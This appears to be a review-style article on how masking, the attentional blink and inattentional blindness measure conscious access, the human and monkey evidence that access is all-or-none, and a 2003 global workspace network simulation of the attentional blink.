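# Reproducing psychophysical signatures of conscious access in artificial networks

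## Conscious access and the effects used to measure it

Backward masking is the loss of visibility of a brief image when another image follows it closely. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) tested it on twelve volunteers in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. In each trial, the volunteer looked at a small cross in the middle of a screen, and a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared near it for 16 milliseconds. Four letters, two Ms and two Es, then appeared around the place where the digit had been and stayed for 250 milliseconds. The volunteer had to decide whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, and then rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a bar from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". People nearly always saw the digit when the letters came 100 milliseconds after it, but mostly reported no digit when the letters came after 16 milliseconds,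 although it had been on the screen for just as long.

Psychologists describe this as a difference in conscious access, the availability of information for report, reasoning and flexible control of action. A signature of conscious access is a measurable pattern in behaviour or brain activity that researchers treat as a sign of it. For example, visibility rises as the mask comes later. Many artificial networks reproduce this pattern and several others, so they have become a common tool for testing theories of how access works.

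Access, such as being able to say that the digit was a 6, differs from phenomenal consciousness, the felt experience of seeing it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) makes the same distinction, following the philosopher Ned Block. The two usually occur together in daily life, but whether one can occur without the other is disputed. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of feeling your feet in your shoes. Some theorists hold that you have this feeling all day, even while it has almost no influence on what you say or do. Others reply that it arises only when you check for it, much as a refrigerator light comes on only when you open the door. Experiments that rely on report cannot easily settle this, because they ask people to check. They can measure access, however, and psychologists have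 three standard ways of making access fail.

### Backward masking

The main variable in a masking experiment is the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time from the start of one stimulus to the start of the next. Del Cul and colleagues used six SOAs between 16 and 100 milliseconds and counted a digit as seen when its visibility rating passed a quarter of the scale. The share of seen digits changed little between 16 and 33 milliseconds, climbed steeply between 33 and 66, and then levelled off. This S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, is an example of a psychometric function, which relates the strength or timing of a stimulus to the rate of detection or report. The experimenters took the steepest point of the curve as the threshold, which averaged 44 milliseconds for the visibility ratings and 41 for the comparison with 5.

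At SOAs of 50 and 66 milliseconds, when people rated the digit as unseen, they still compared it with 5 more accurately than chance. Some information about the digit evidently affected their comparison but not their rating, so a modeller has to choose whether a network's output represents the comparison or the rating.

In metacontrast, a form of backward masking in which the mask surrounds the target without overlapping it, visibility instead follows a U-shaped curve as SOA increases. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* (2011) reports the strongest suppression at SOAs of about 20 to 80 milliseconds, and little suppression when target and mask start together or more than 150 milliseconds apart.

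In *Metacontrast masking does not change with different display technologies*, Trußner, Albrecht and Mattler (2024) measured the U-shaped curve in people who had to say whether a 20-millisecond target was a square or a diamond. They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well people can tell two things apart, separately from any preference for one answer. A d′ of zero means guessing. For black shapes on one type of monitor, the average d′ was 1.74 at an SOA of 20 milliseconds, 1.21 at 30, 1.78 at 80 and 2.5 at 120. For somebody with no preference between the answers, accuracy would fall from about 81 to 73 per cent, then rise to 89.

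The average hides variation between people and between sessions. Of the sixteen people in that experiment, only four produced a U (called type B) in every session. Five produced a steadily rising curve (type A) every time, and the curves of the other seven varied from session to session. Trußner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which changing the mask's duration by 8 milliseconds turned a U almost completely into a rising curve. A network that reproduces "the" metacontrast curve has therefore reproduced an average over people whose curves differ, under one set of display conditions.

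### The attentional blink

In the attentional blink, a second target is hard to report because of the first target, not just because of a mask. The experimenter shows a stream of ten or fifteen letters in one place, at about ten per second. The first target (T1) might be a white letter among black ones, and the second (T2) a black X somewhere after it. The volunteer reports both at the end, without time pressure. The experimenter varies the lag, which is T2's position counted from T1. At lag 1, T2 directly follows T1, and at lag 2, one letter separates them. The analysis includes only trials in which the volunteer reports T1 correctly, because the experiment tests what happens to T2 once T1 has been taken in.

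People report a single target in such a stream almost perfectly. With two targets, they often miss the second (T2) when it comes roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first (T1). T2 report is fairly high at lag 1, when T2 immediately follows T1, then drops at lag 2 and recovers over the following positions. Psychologists call the relatively good performance at lag 1 "lag-1 sparing". In an online replication described in the 2014 paper *QRTEngine*, people detected T2 on 54 per cent of trials at lag 1 and 41 per cent at lag 2, with a gradual recovery up to lag 7. An earlier online experiment had found 43 and 23 per cent. The dip after lag 1 is consistent, but its depth depends on the stimuli and the people.

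Lag-1 sparing makes the attentional blink a useful test for models, because any explanation has to let the item immediately after T1 through along with T1 but block the second or third. If processing T1 simply blocked whatever came next, people would miss T2 most often when it immediately followed T1.

The blink also appears to occur late in processing. According to *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, an unreported T2 still evokes normal early visual responses and a normal brain response to its meaning. The reviewer describes a bottleneck in which the brain recognises T2 but cannot start storing it in working memory until it has stored T1. Researchers are still weighing other explanations.

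### Inattentional blindness

The third effect, inattentional blindness, does not require brief images or a fast stream. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. Viewers silently counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players and was in view for five seconds. After writing down their counts, viewers were asked a series of questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Of 192 viewers, 46 per cent had missed the event.

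Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected stimulus while attending to something else. It yields a rate for each condition rather than a smooth curve, because each person can be surprised only once. The rate varies with the task and with how closely the stimulus resembles what people are attending to. The share of viewers who noticed fell from 64 to 45 per cent when they had to keep separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. Of those following the team in black shirts, 58 per cent noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27 per cent of those following the team in white shirts.

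An older version of the task is closer to a masking trial. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock had people judge which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an extra object appeared with the cross. About a quarter of people missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object was off to one side. About three quarters missed it when it appeared where they were looking and the cross was off to one side.

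Simons and Chabris argue against the idea that people see the object and then forget it before anybody asks. They cite an earlier study of the umbrella woman, in which stopping the video as soon as she had left the scene did not raise the share of people who noticed her, and stopping it while she was still in the middle of the court lowered that share to 7 per cent.

A more serious doubt is that people who are unsure may answer "no" to be safe, and repeating a yes-or-no question does not remove that caution. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with more than 25,000 participants, and followed the usual question with a forced choice about the object. In the first experiment, 29 per cent denied noticing an extra line beside the cross, yet 64 per cent of them then picked the correct side, compared with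 the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a later experiment with moving shapes, the researchers also asked people who had been shown nothing extra. About 7 per cent of them said "yes", compared with 71 per cent of those shown an object. From these two rates, the researchers calculated that people were biased overall towards answering "no".

The people who said they did not notice the object were therefore a mixed group. Some had no usable information about it, while others had a little and were cautious. The analysis pools everybody's single answer, so it cannot separate the two. Nartker and colleagues think inattention may degrade awareness without abolishing it, but their data also fit the view that unconscious information guides the forced choice. Models need to account for the fact that a failure to report depends on a decision rule as well as on perception.

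### The workspace theory and its rivals

Many of the models are based on the global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed with colleagues from an earlier proposal by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for things such as faces, speech, movement and memory, that work in parallel and largely without consciousness. Most of what they compute stays local and fades within moments.

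The processors also connect to the workspace, a network of neurons with long-range axons that is especially dense in the frontal and parietal cortex. The workspace can hold very little at a time, so representations compete for it. A representation is more likely to win if its sensory signal is strong and if attention from higher areas amplifies it. Once a representation begins to enter the workspace, workspace neurons send signals back to the processors that carry it. Those processors respond more strongly, and their output helps keep the workspace neurons active. Past a threshold, this loop becomes self-sustaining, and activity suddenly becomes widespread and lasting. The theory's proponents call this change ignition. Other workspace neurons are inhibited during this time, so a second item has to wait. The workspace then broadcasts the winning content to the processors for speech, memory,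 planning and movement. According to the theory, this broadcast is conscious access.

*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) classifies failures of access by signal strength and attention. Processing is subliminal when the signal is too weak or too brief to set off ignition, however closely the person attends, as with the masked digit. Processing is preconscious when the signal is strong enough but attention is elsewhere, as with the gorilla and with T2 during the blink. A preconscious item can survive in a sensory store for a few hundred milliseconds and may still reach the workspace if the workspace becomes free in time. During the blink, the next letter in the stream usually overwrites the item first. Processing is conscious when strength and attention together carry the item over the threshold.

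The scheme is appealing largely because it gives a single account of three different laboratory effects. It is an account of access, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read the theory as also covering felt experience. Their reading requires an additional premise, which none of the three curves tests.

Two families of rival theories place the threshold for conscious experience elsewhere. Recurrent processing theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, places it within the visual system, at the point where later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and activity begins to reverberate locally. On this view, frontal and parietal activity matters for reporting an experience, but the experience can occur without it.

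Higher-order theories hold that a perceptual state becomes conscious only when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Without this second representation, a visual signal stays unconscious, however strong it is and however widely it has spread.

### Models, parameters and fits

Each of these theories can accommodate a sigmoid or a dip at lag 2 when it is stated only in words. A computational model makes a theory's assumptions explicit as equations or a program. It takes a description of the stimuli (a digit at time zero, a mask 50 milliseconds later) and computes a quantity to compare with the data, such as the probability of a "seen" response.

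Most models contain free parameters, numbers that the theory leaves open and that the modeller sets. Fitting means searching for the values that bring the computed results closest to the observed ones, often by making the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. The sigmoid for masking is a simple case. A common form is

p(SOA) = a + b / (1 + exp(−k × (SOA − m)))

where a is the floor of the curve, b its height above the floor, k its steepness and m the SOA at its steepest point. With a = 0, b = 1, k = 0.15 and m = 44, the formula gives 16 per cent seen at 33 milliseconds and 96 per cent at 66, roughly the kind of transition that masking experiments show. But the formula describes the data and contains no mechanism. Four adjustable numbers will follow almost any smooth rise from one level to another, whatever produced it.

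Part of the success of models with a mechanism can also come from fitting. *A simple model of the attentional blink* (2022) explains lag-1 sparing by the overlap between the responses to T1 and T2 when one directly follows the other. The paper sets the amount of noise in the model by simulating 2,000 trials at each lag and keeping only the values that gave the human pattern: no blink at lag 1, a blink at lag 2, and none from lag 5 onwards. The product of the three probabilities had to be at least 0.2, so a probability of 0.6 for each would have been enough. The selected values show that the mechanism can produce the human pattern, but the model's later match to that pattern is expected because the values were chosen to produce it.

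In a trained network, an optimisation procedure sets the connections, sometimes millions of them, so that the network performs a task such as recognising digits. If the network then shows an attentional blink or a masking curve, and its training used no human curves, nobody has fitted the effect in the ordinary sense. But the designer still chose the architecture, the noise and the way of reading out a "report".

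Networks of all these kinds, some with a workspace and some without, now miss targets much as people do and produce the same curves, though nobody claims that they are conscious. The match might be evidence about how access works in the brain, or it might arise easily in any system that has limited capacity and a noisy threshold.

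## Evidence from people that access is all-or-none

The S-shaped masking curve could have two explanations. The brain's response to the digit might grow smoothly as the mask comes later, with people answering "seen" once it passes some level. Or the response might always be either weak or strong, and be strong on more trials as the mask comes later. The workspace theory predicts the second pattern, because in that theory a stimulus either sets off ignition or does not. The share of "seen" answers can rise in the same way in both cases, so the evidence for ignition comes mainly from brain recordings and from rating scales that allow answers between yes and no.

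### Late brain responses in the masking experiment

Del Cul and colleagues recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while volunteers judged the masked digits. Averaging such recordings over many trials gives a series of positive and negative waves. The mask produces its own waves, which overlap with those from the digit, so the experimenters included trials with a mask but no digit. They subtracted the average response on those trials from the response to digit and mask together.

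Two early waves, which began about 85 and 150 milliseconds after the digit, did not change significantly with the SOA, so visual areas evidently responded to many digits that people missed. Other waves grew as the mask came later, but they rose fastest between SOAs of 16 and 50 milliseconds and then flattened, which does not match people's reports. One of these waves started at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a fixed time after the mask, which suggests that the mask interrupted processing of the digit.

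Only the P3, a positive wave also known as the P300 or P3b, followed the curve of report. It began about 270 milliseconds after the digit and peaked about 100 milliseconds later. The researchers compared each wave's growth on the steep part of the curve, between 33 and 66 milliseconds, with its growth on the flatter parts on either side. Only the P3 grew significantly more on the steep part.

They also analyzed trials with an SOA of 50 milliseconds, where the stimulus timing was constant but people's answers varied. Nine of the twelve volunteers had enough "seen" and "unseen" trials for a comparison. The average responses to seen and unseen digits coincided until about 270 milliseconds, when the response to seen digits became larger. The researchers also used the pattern on the scalp to estimate which parts of the cortex were active. Before about 300 milliseconds, activity moved forward from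 the back of the brain and grew gradually with the SOA. Then, only at SOAs where people usually saw the digit, it rose suddenly across frontal, parietal and temporal areas, with a second peak in visual areas. This closely resembles ignition, although scalp recordings locate activity only roughly.

Unseen digits at 50 milliseconds still produced a small P3 compared with trials without a digit. Del Cul and colleagues interpret this as activity that starts to spread and then dies out. The average alone cannot confirm this, because a small P3 on every unseen trial could produce the same average as a full P3 on a few of them.

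### Ratings and the case for graded awareness

In the masking experiment, the visibility ratings fell into two groups, with a gap at about a quarter of the scale. Ratings were above this gap on 0.3 per cent of trials with no digit and 97.4 per cent of trials in which the mask came after 100 milliseconds.

Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, had already found something similar in the attentional blink. They asked people to rate the visibility of target words on a continuous scale, but people used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or did not detect it at all. A rating experiment published with a 2003 simulation of the workspace produced the same pattern.

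The result is striking because a partly blocked word could easily have seemed faint. But the result depends on how people use the rating scale. In response, Overgaard, Rote and colleagues compared methods of report during a visual task in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (2006). They contrasted a sharp transition with the view that conscious perception varies continuously in clarity and includes vague states at the fringe of consciousness. If that view is right, a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility" may encourage people to rate vague experiences at one end or the other.

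The choice of stimulus may also matter. People tend to either read a word or not, whereas a line or a patch of colour can look more or less clear. Even a truly graded rating would not rule out ignition. If each feature of a face either reached the workspace or did not, somebody with access to half of the features could reasonably choose the middle of the scale. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the brain's response, the experience or the answer is supposed to be all-or-none. A modeller who reports a "bimodal" output, one that falls into two groups, has to say which of these it represents.

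Cautious reporting is a further problem. Liu (2025) explains in *Did you see it?* that it can artificially improve the apparent match between brain measures and conscious or unconscious experience. If someone answers "unseen" after a faint glimpse, the trial is grouped with the unseen ones despite some awareness, and its brain activity then looks like unconscious processing. The small P3 to unseen digits could come partly from such trials.

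### Two states or one steep curve

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) pointed out a weakness in the masking evidence. An average brain response can follow an S-shaped curve even without two states, because brain activity need not grow in proportion to stimulus strength. They instead measured how much the response varied between trials with the same stimulus.

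Suppose that a share p of trials end in a high state with average activity H, and the rest in a low state with average activity L. If activity within each state has a standard deviation of s, then over all trials

variance = s² + p(1 − p)(H − L)²

The last term is largest when p is one half, at the threshold. With L = 0, H = 10 and s = 2, the standard deviation is about 3 when 5 or 95 per cent of trials reach the high state, and about 5.4 when half do. A single state whose average rises steeply has no such term, so its variability need not peak at the threshold. Sergent and colleagues call the two-state pattern a bifurcation. A bistable system, which has two stable states under the same input, would produce it.

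Twenty people listened for 200-millisecond French vowels in continuous noise. The vowels came at five levels of loudness relative to the noise, with 160 trials at each level. Listeners identified the vowel and then rated how audible it had been. Near the threshold, their ratings fell into two groups, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale, and the variability of the ratings peaked for all twenty listeners.

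Up to about 200 milliseconds after the vowel, variability between trials in the scalp recordings stayed flat or rose slightly with loudness. From about 250 milliseconds, it peaked near the threshold. The researchers fitted a one-state and a two-state model to single trials and tested them on trials they had held back. The one-state model did better before 250 milliseconds, and the two-state model did better for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. The state assigned to each trial also predicted fairly well whether the listener would report hearing the vowel, even though the model was fitted without the listener's answers.

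This is stronger evidence for a jump than the P3 curve is, because here the two explanations predict different results. It also extends the finding to hearing, using simple sounds and no mask.

### Where missed signals fade

Scalp recordings reveal little about where in the brain the signal from a missed stimulus is lost. Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The threshold for conscious report*, using electrodes in monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex; V4, a later visual area; and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On half of the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkey looked at where the circle had been, or at a small grey dot to indicate that there had been no circle.

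The researchers divided the circles into three groups by contrast and compared hits and misses at the same contrast. For the faintest circles, activity on missed trials was 46 per cent of its level on hits in V1 and 14 per cent in V4, so most of the signal had faded before it got beyond the visual cortex. For the easiest circles, activity on missed trials was 83 per cent of its level on hits in V4, but 22 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. Some of these missed circles produced as much activity in V4 as fainter circles that the monkeys reported. A strong visual response was therefore not enough for report, whereas prefrontal activity separated hits from misses at every contrast.

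Prefrontal activity also rose when a monkey reported a circle that was not there. The researchers reproduced this with a small model that had one variable for each of five brain regions and strong mutual connections between its parietal and frontal units. Once activity in those units passed a threshold, it sustained itself. Random fluctuations occasionally pushed activity past the threshold without a stimulus, producing a false alarm.

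Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people decide whether a faint signal is present, assumes a decision threshold but does not specify what it is in the brain. Based on the model, Van Vugt and colleagues propose that the threshold is the amount of activity needed for ignition. In their recordings, higher activity before the stimulus was associated with more false alarms, as though the cortex had started closer to the threshold. They also found other brain states in which signals travelled forward more efficiently and hits were more common, with little change in false alarms.

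On this proposal, a more cautious observer's cortex starts further from ignition. But caution could also affect the answer after ignition, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes, and the recorded prefrontal neurons help to plan eye movements. The researchers note that their design did not separate the brain regions needed for experience from those needed for report.

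### Does late activity come from reporting?

In most of the human evidence, late brain activity might reflect the extra work people do on a stimulus they have seen, rather than access itself. Somebody who sees a digit can compare it with 5, hold it in memory, judge how clear it was and prepare an answer, while somebody who misses it can do much less. A person who hears a vowel and could name it has access to it even if nobody asks them to, so a signature of access should still appear when there is no task.

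Sergent and colleagues tested this by having the same twenty people hear the vowels in a second session with no task on the sounds. Between the sounds, people answered quiz questions, responded to a green circle or said what was on their minds. The P3 disappeared, but other activity continued until about 700 milliseconds, with a different distribution over the scalp. The variability of this activity still peaked at intermediate loudness, but the peak moved towards louder sounds, as expected from people who were not listening for them. When asked what was on their minds, people answered "the sound" 19 per cent of the time, and the state of the preceding brain response predicted those answers better than chance.

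Sergent and colleagues concluded that the P3 reflects decisions that accompany access, not access itself. They proposed that without a task, information enters a "global playground", a broad network that shares and holds it for a few hundred milliseconds. When there is a task, areas involved in decisions also become active and turn the playground into a workspace. On this account, access still involves a jump, but the P3 is not its sign. It is also unclear how widespread the activity is. Some of it seemed to come from frontal areas, but the researchers could not rule out that it came from the temporal lobes, near the auditory cortex, and that their method had placed it too far forward.

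In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to vision. They showed faces for 8 milliseconds, followed by masks at five SOAs from 17 to 83 milliseconds. In the half of the experiment where people had to report the faces, they saw 4 per cent of them at an SOA of 33 milliseconds, 58 per cent at 50 and 89 per cent at 67. In the other half, people saw the same kind of display but pressed a button only for an occasional green ring. The main analysis covered 25 people.

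With report, the P3 followed the visibility of the faces fairly closely, though it kept growing at the longest SOA. Without report, the P3 disappeared, and so did a second sign of sustained activity, which came from a program trained to detect from the brain signals whether a face had been present. With report, a program trained on late activity at one moment also worked at other late moments, so the pattern was stable, but without report it worked only close to the moment it was trained on.

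One wave did match the visibility curve when people did not have to report what they saw. It occurred over the front and centre of the head between 250 and 290 milliseconds, hardly differed between the two shortest SOAs or between the two longest, and rose in between. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it reflects awareness and that the P3 hid it when people had to report. However, their main test used average amplitudes, so a response with a single state could also pass it if its amplitude rose steeply with SOA. When they looked for a peak in variability, they found only weak signs of one without report and none with it.

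Both experiments suggest that a change occurs at about 250 to 300 milliseconds even without a task. In hearing, the activity then lasted for several hundred milliseconds, but in vision the wave was brief. The brief wave fits ignition less well, because ignition is supposed to be sustained as well as sudden. Such experiments also cannot show that people perceived the stimuli equally well with and without a task, or that they did nothing with the stimuli when they had no task, since someone who notices a face may well think about it unprompted.

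Other studies have found widespread brain activity without report. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to test 65 people, including some trials without report. Many cortical and subcortical regions still responded differently to perceived and unperceived stimuli. The blood response takes seconds, so it cannot show whether these regions became active suddenly or together. Block describes recordings from monkeys whose two eyes received conflicting images, so their perception alternated between the two. Researchers could tell from prefrontal activity which image the animal was perceiving, even though it had no task. This shows that the prefrontal cortex carries the information, but access may not depend on it.

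### The workspace theory's predictions in the Cogitate experiment

The largest test of the theory's claims about ignition used only clearly visible stimuli. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of the two theories agreed on predictions before data collection and researchers from neither camp ran the experiment. Integrated information theory, the competitor, ties consciousness to how a network influences itself and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

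The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specific targets. The researchers used fMRI with 120 people and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 102. The other 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls.

The agreed prediction for the workspace theory was a brief burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared, then a quiet period, and a second burst after the image disappeared. The second burst would mark the update of the workspace from the image to the blank screen. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when an image appeared. None showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A more exploratory search found one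 prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but both came earlier than predicted.

The prefrontal cortex also carried less of the content than the theory suggests. Using electrodes there, a trained program could tell faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with over 95 per cent using electrodes at the back of the brain. It could not tell from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was turned, though participants could plainly see this. Magnetic recordings revealed the direction of the face at slightly above chance, but the signal may have leaked from areas further back. Results for communication between areas were mixed. The measure of synchrony chosen in advance did not support the workspace theory, but another measure, tried afterwards, showed links between prefrontal and visual areas at about the predicted time. Some predictions of integrated information theory also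 failed, chiefly that of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex.

Defenders of the workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, stressing that the prefrontal cortex had responded briefly when an image appeared, within the expected period, regardless of how long the image lasted or whether it mattered for the task. They also argued that an experiment with only visible images could not test the theory's central prediction, which concerns the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

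The objection is fair, but it also weakens the supporting evidence, because without unseen images for comparison, a brief response when an image appears might be ignition or might be something that unseen images also produce. The missing second burst is harder to dismiss, because the theory's supporters had agreed to that prediction in advance. It counts most against the theory's account of how the workspace's contents change when an image disappears, which is a separate question from the threshold for a masked digit.

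The test also focused on the prefrontal cortex, but the workspace includes parietal areas too. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (2024) reports that late V1 activity linked to report in mice depended on the prefrontal cortex only through the parietal cortex. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

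### What a model has to match

In this list, "disputed" means that researchers disagree about whether the pattern is a sign of access.

- The share of reported targets follows an S-shaped curve as the mask comes later.
- Early visual areas respond to stimuli that people or monkeys miss. Very faint stimuli fade early, while stronger ones can fail at a later stage.
- False alarms come with prefrontal activity although there is no stimulus (disputed, because that activity may belong to the planned response).
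- Visibility ratings near the threshold fall into two groups (disputed, because the scale and the stimulus may affect this).
- From about 250 milliseconds, brain activity varies most between trials at the threshold (disputed, because the evidence is clear for vowels but weak for masked faces).
- Late, sustained activity spreads across frontal and parietal areas when people see and report a stimulus (disputed, because the P3 and some of the other late activity disappear without a task).
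- The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when a clearly visible image appears, with no matching response when it disappears (disputed, because the experiment included no unseen images).

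## Simulations built from the global neuronal workspace theory

In 2003, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux tried to explain several signatures of access with one simulated mechanism. By then, researchers had proposed many signs of consciousness in brain recordings, including sustained activity in V1, the P3 and fast rhythms shared by distant areas, and they often treated these as competing answers. Dehaene and colleagues suspected that a single event produced them all, in which activity across the brain settles into a temporary, self-sustaining state. They chose the attentional blink as their test case. Sergent's doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), reprinted the paper with the accompanying experiments.

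The model covers only a small part of a brain. In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) attributed this limit to the level of detail. When they simulated the firing of individual neurons in detail, as in the 2003 model and its 2005 successor, they could cover only a fragment of the workspace and no complete task. With coarse units, each standing for a neuron or a cluster of neurons, they could simulate a whole task, such as a planning puzzle. They called all of these simulations partial and incomplete.

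### The network of 2003

The network has 960 simulated neurons in eight columns. Each column represents a small patch of cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals to it. Each has 80 excitatory neurons, which make the neurons they contact more likely to fire, and 40 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. The columns form four levels, A to D, with one column for T1 and one for T2 at each level. Levels A and B represent perceptual areas, while C and D represent higher areas, including parts of the parietal and frontal cortex, where the workspace lies according to the theory.

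Every neuron follows an equation for its voltage V, which in simplified form is

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_rest) − I

where C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g is the leakiness of its membrane, V_rest is −67 millivolts and I is the sum of all other currents, including those from other neurons. The leak pulls the voltage back towards V_rest, and excitatory input raises it. When V passes −48 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage drops to −80 millivolts for 4 milliseconds, and the neurons it contacts receive the signal after a short delay.

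Bottom-up signals are fast. They pass from each level to the next in 3 milliseconds and act through AMPA receptors, whose effect fades within a few milliseconds. Top-down signals run from each level to every level below it and take 8 to 14 milliseconds, depending on the distance. They act through NMDA receptors, whose effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. How well an NMDA channel conducts also depends on the voltage of the receiving neuron, through the factor

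m(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × exp(−V / 16.1))

This factor is about 5 per cent at −67 millivolts and 15 per cent at −48. A top-down signal therefore has little effect on a resting neuron but a larger effect on one that a stimulus has already brought close to firing. Where bottom-up and top-down signals meet, they can sustain each other.

The columns for T1 and T2 inhibit each other at levels C and D, but not at levels A and B. The connections between them are five times as strong as the inhibitory connections inside a column. The modellers limited competition to levels C and D because people show an attentional blink even when the two targets appear in different places, or when one is visual and the other is a sound, so the interference probably occurs late in processing.

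### How the first target shuts out the second

Each simulated trial starts with a 40-millisecond pulse to the thalamic neurons for T1. A burst of firing spreads from level A to level D, and the higher levels send signals back down. About 80 milliseconds later, the T1 neurons are firing continuously, and inhibition suppresses the T2 neurons at levels C and D. This lasts until another current, which makes neurons harder to excite the longer they fire, stops the activity.

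A similar pulse for T2 follows the T1 pulse by 0 to 400 milliseconds. At a lag of 150 milliseconds, T2 produces a burst at levels A and B, but inhibition at C and D stops it there. Without top-down signals to amplify it, the burst dies out. At a lag of 250 milliseconds, the activity from T1 has faded, and T2 ignites just as T1 did.

The network cannot give reports, so the modellers used the firing rate of T2 neurons at level C or D as a measure of whether T2 could be reported. This rate dips and then recovers as the lag grows, while firing at levels A and B hardly changes. Likewise, in human brain recordings, a missed T2 still evokes early visual responses, but the P3 collapses. The simulated trials also show a drop in gamma rhythms (20 to 100 Hz) during the blink.

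The simulated curve has the right shape, but its blink comes too early. The network's blink is present at 100 milliseconds and over by 250. In the human experiment reported in the same paper, the average visibility of T2 fell from 73 per cent of the scale at a lag of 86 milliseconds to a low of 51.5 per cent at 258, about the lag where the network had recovered, and rose to 80 per cent at 688. The modellers attributed this mismatch partly to the signal delays, which they had estimated from the visual areas of monkeys and which should be longer between distant areas of a human brain. The network also lacks lag-1 sparing in the usual sense. T2 reaches the workspace if it coincides with T1, but a lag of 100 milliseconds, which is lag 1 in a stream of ten letters per second, already produces a blink.

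To find out what the blink depended on, the modellers removed the top-down connections, halved their strength, or kept only those between neighbouring levels. In all three cases, activity from T2 reached levels C and D at a lag of 100 milliseconds, and the blink disappeared. They concluded that long-range connections are critical to the effect, which seems right because T1 cannot hold the workspace for long without them. But the altered network may not have had access to both targets. In the 2005 version, removing the top-down connections abolished ignition, so the T2 activity at C and D was probably a passing burst. Such a burst counts as a success under the measure of reportability, but not under the theory.

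The modellers set the number of levels, the wiring and the competition at C and D by hand, and took most of the neurons' properties from earlier studies. They adjusted some delays to compensate for the simplified columns. They do not report fitting the model to the human blink curve, and the mismatch in timing suggests that they did not. Because the design already included self-sustaining activity and strong inhibition between the targets, it was almost certain to produce some blocking of T2.

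The network lacks other features of the blink. In people, the blink depends on a mask after T2, but the network receives only a brief pulse, with no mask. The ten people in the experiment also showed a much smaller blink when told to ignore T1, whereas the network has no task and no way to ignore a stimulus. Dehaene (2026), however, said in a lecture at the Collège de France that no task on T1 is necessary, as long as the person consciously perceives it. If T1 is so faint that people only sometimes see it, the blink occurs only when they do. The network should behave the same way, because only an ignited T1 inhibits T2 for long, but the 2003 simulations used a T1 that ignited reliably.

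### The prediction of all-or-none visibility

When the modellers repeated the same lag many times, the firing of T2 neurons at level D fell into two groups, one weak and one strong. The simulation has no moment-to-moment randomness, but the voltages of its neurons oscillate even without a stimulus. The burst is more likely to grow into ignition if T2 arrives when many neurons are close to firing, and it fades if T2 arrives at a less favourable moment.

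The paper therefore predicts that the smooth blink curve is an average over trials with full access to T2 and trials with none.

To test this, the researchers showed ten French students a stream of letter strings, one every 86 milliseconds. The first target (T1) was either XOOX or OXXO, and the second (T2) was a number word that appeared on half of the trials. The visibility scale appeared 215 milliseconds after T2, leaving participants little time to forget the word.

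According to the 2003 paper, the students almost never used the middle of the scale, but the fuller figures in Sergent's thesis are less tidy. At the worst lag, 21.7 per cent of the ratings were at the very bottom and 21.4 per cent at the very top, so more than half fell in between. But even at the longest lag, when the word was easy to see, only about half of the ratings were at the very top. The overall shape of the ratings is better evidence for two states. At every lag from 1 to 6, a mixture of the ratings for absent words and those for clearly visible words accounted for more than 91 per cent of the variance, as two states would produce if the lag changed only how often each one occurred.

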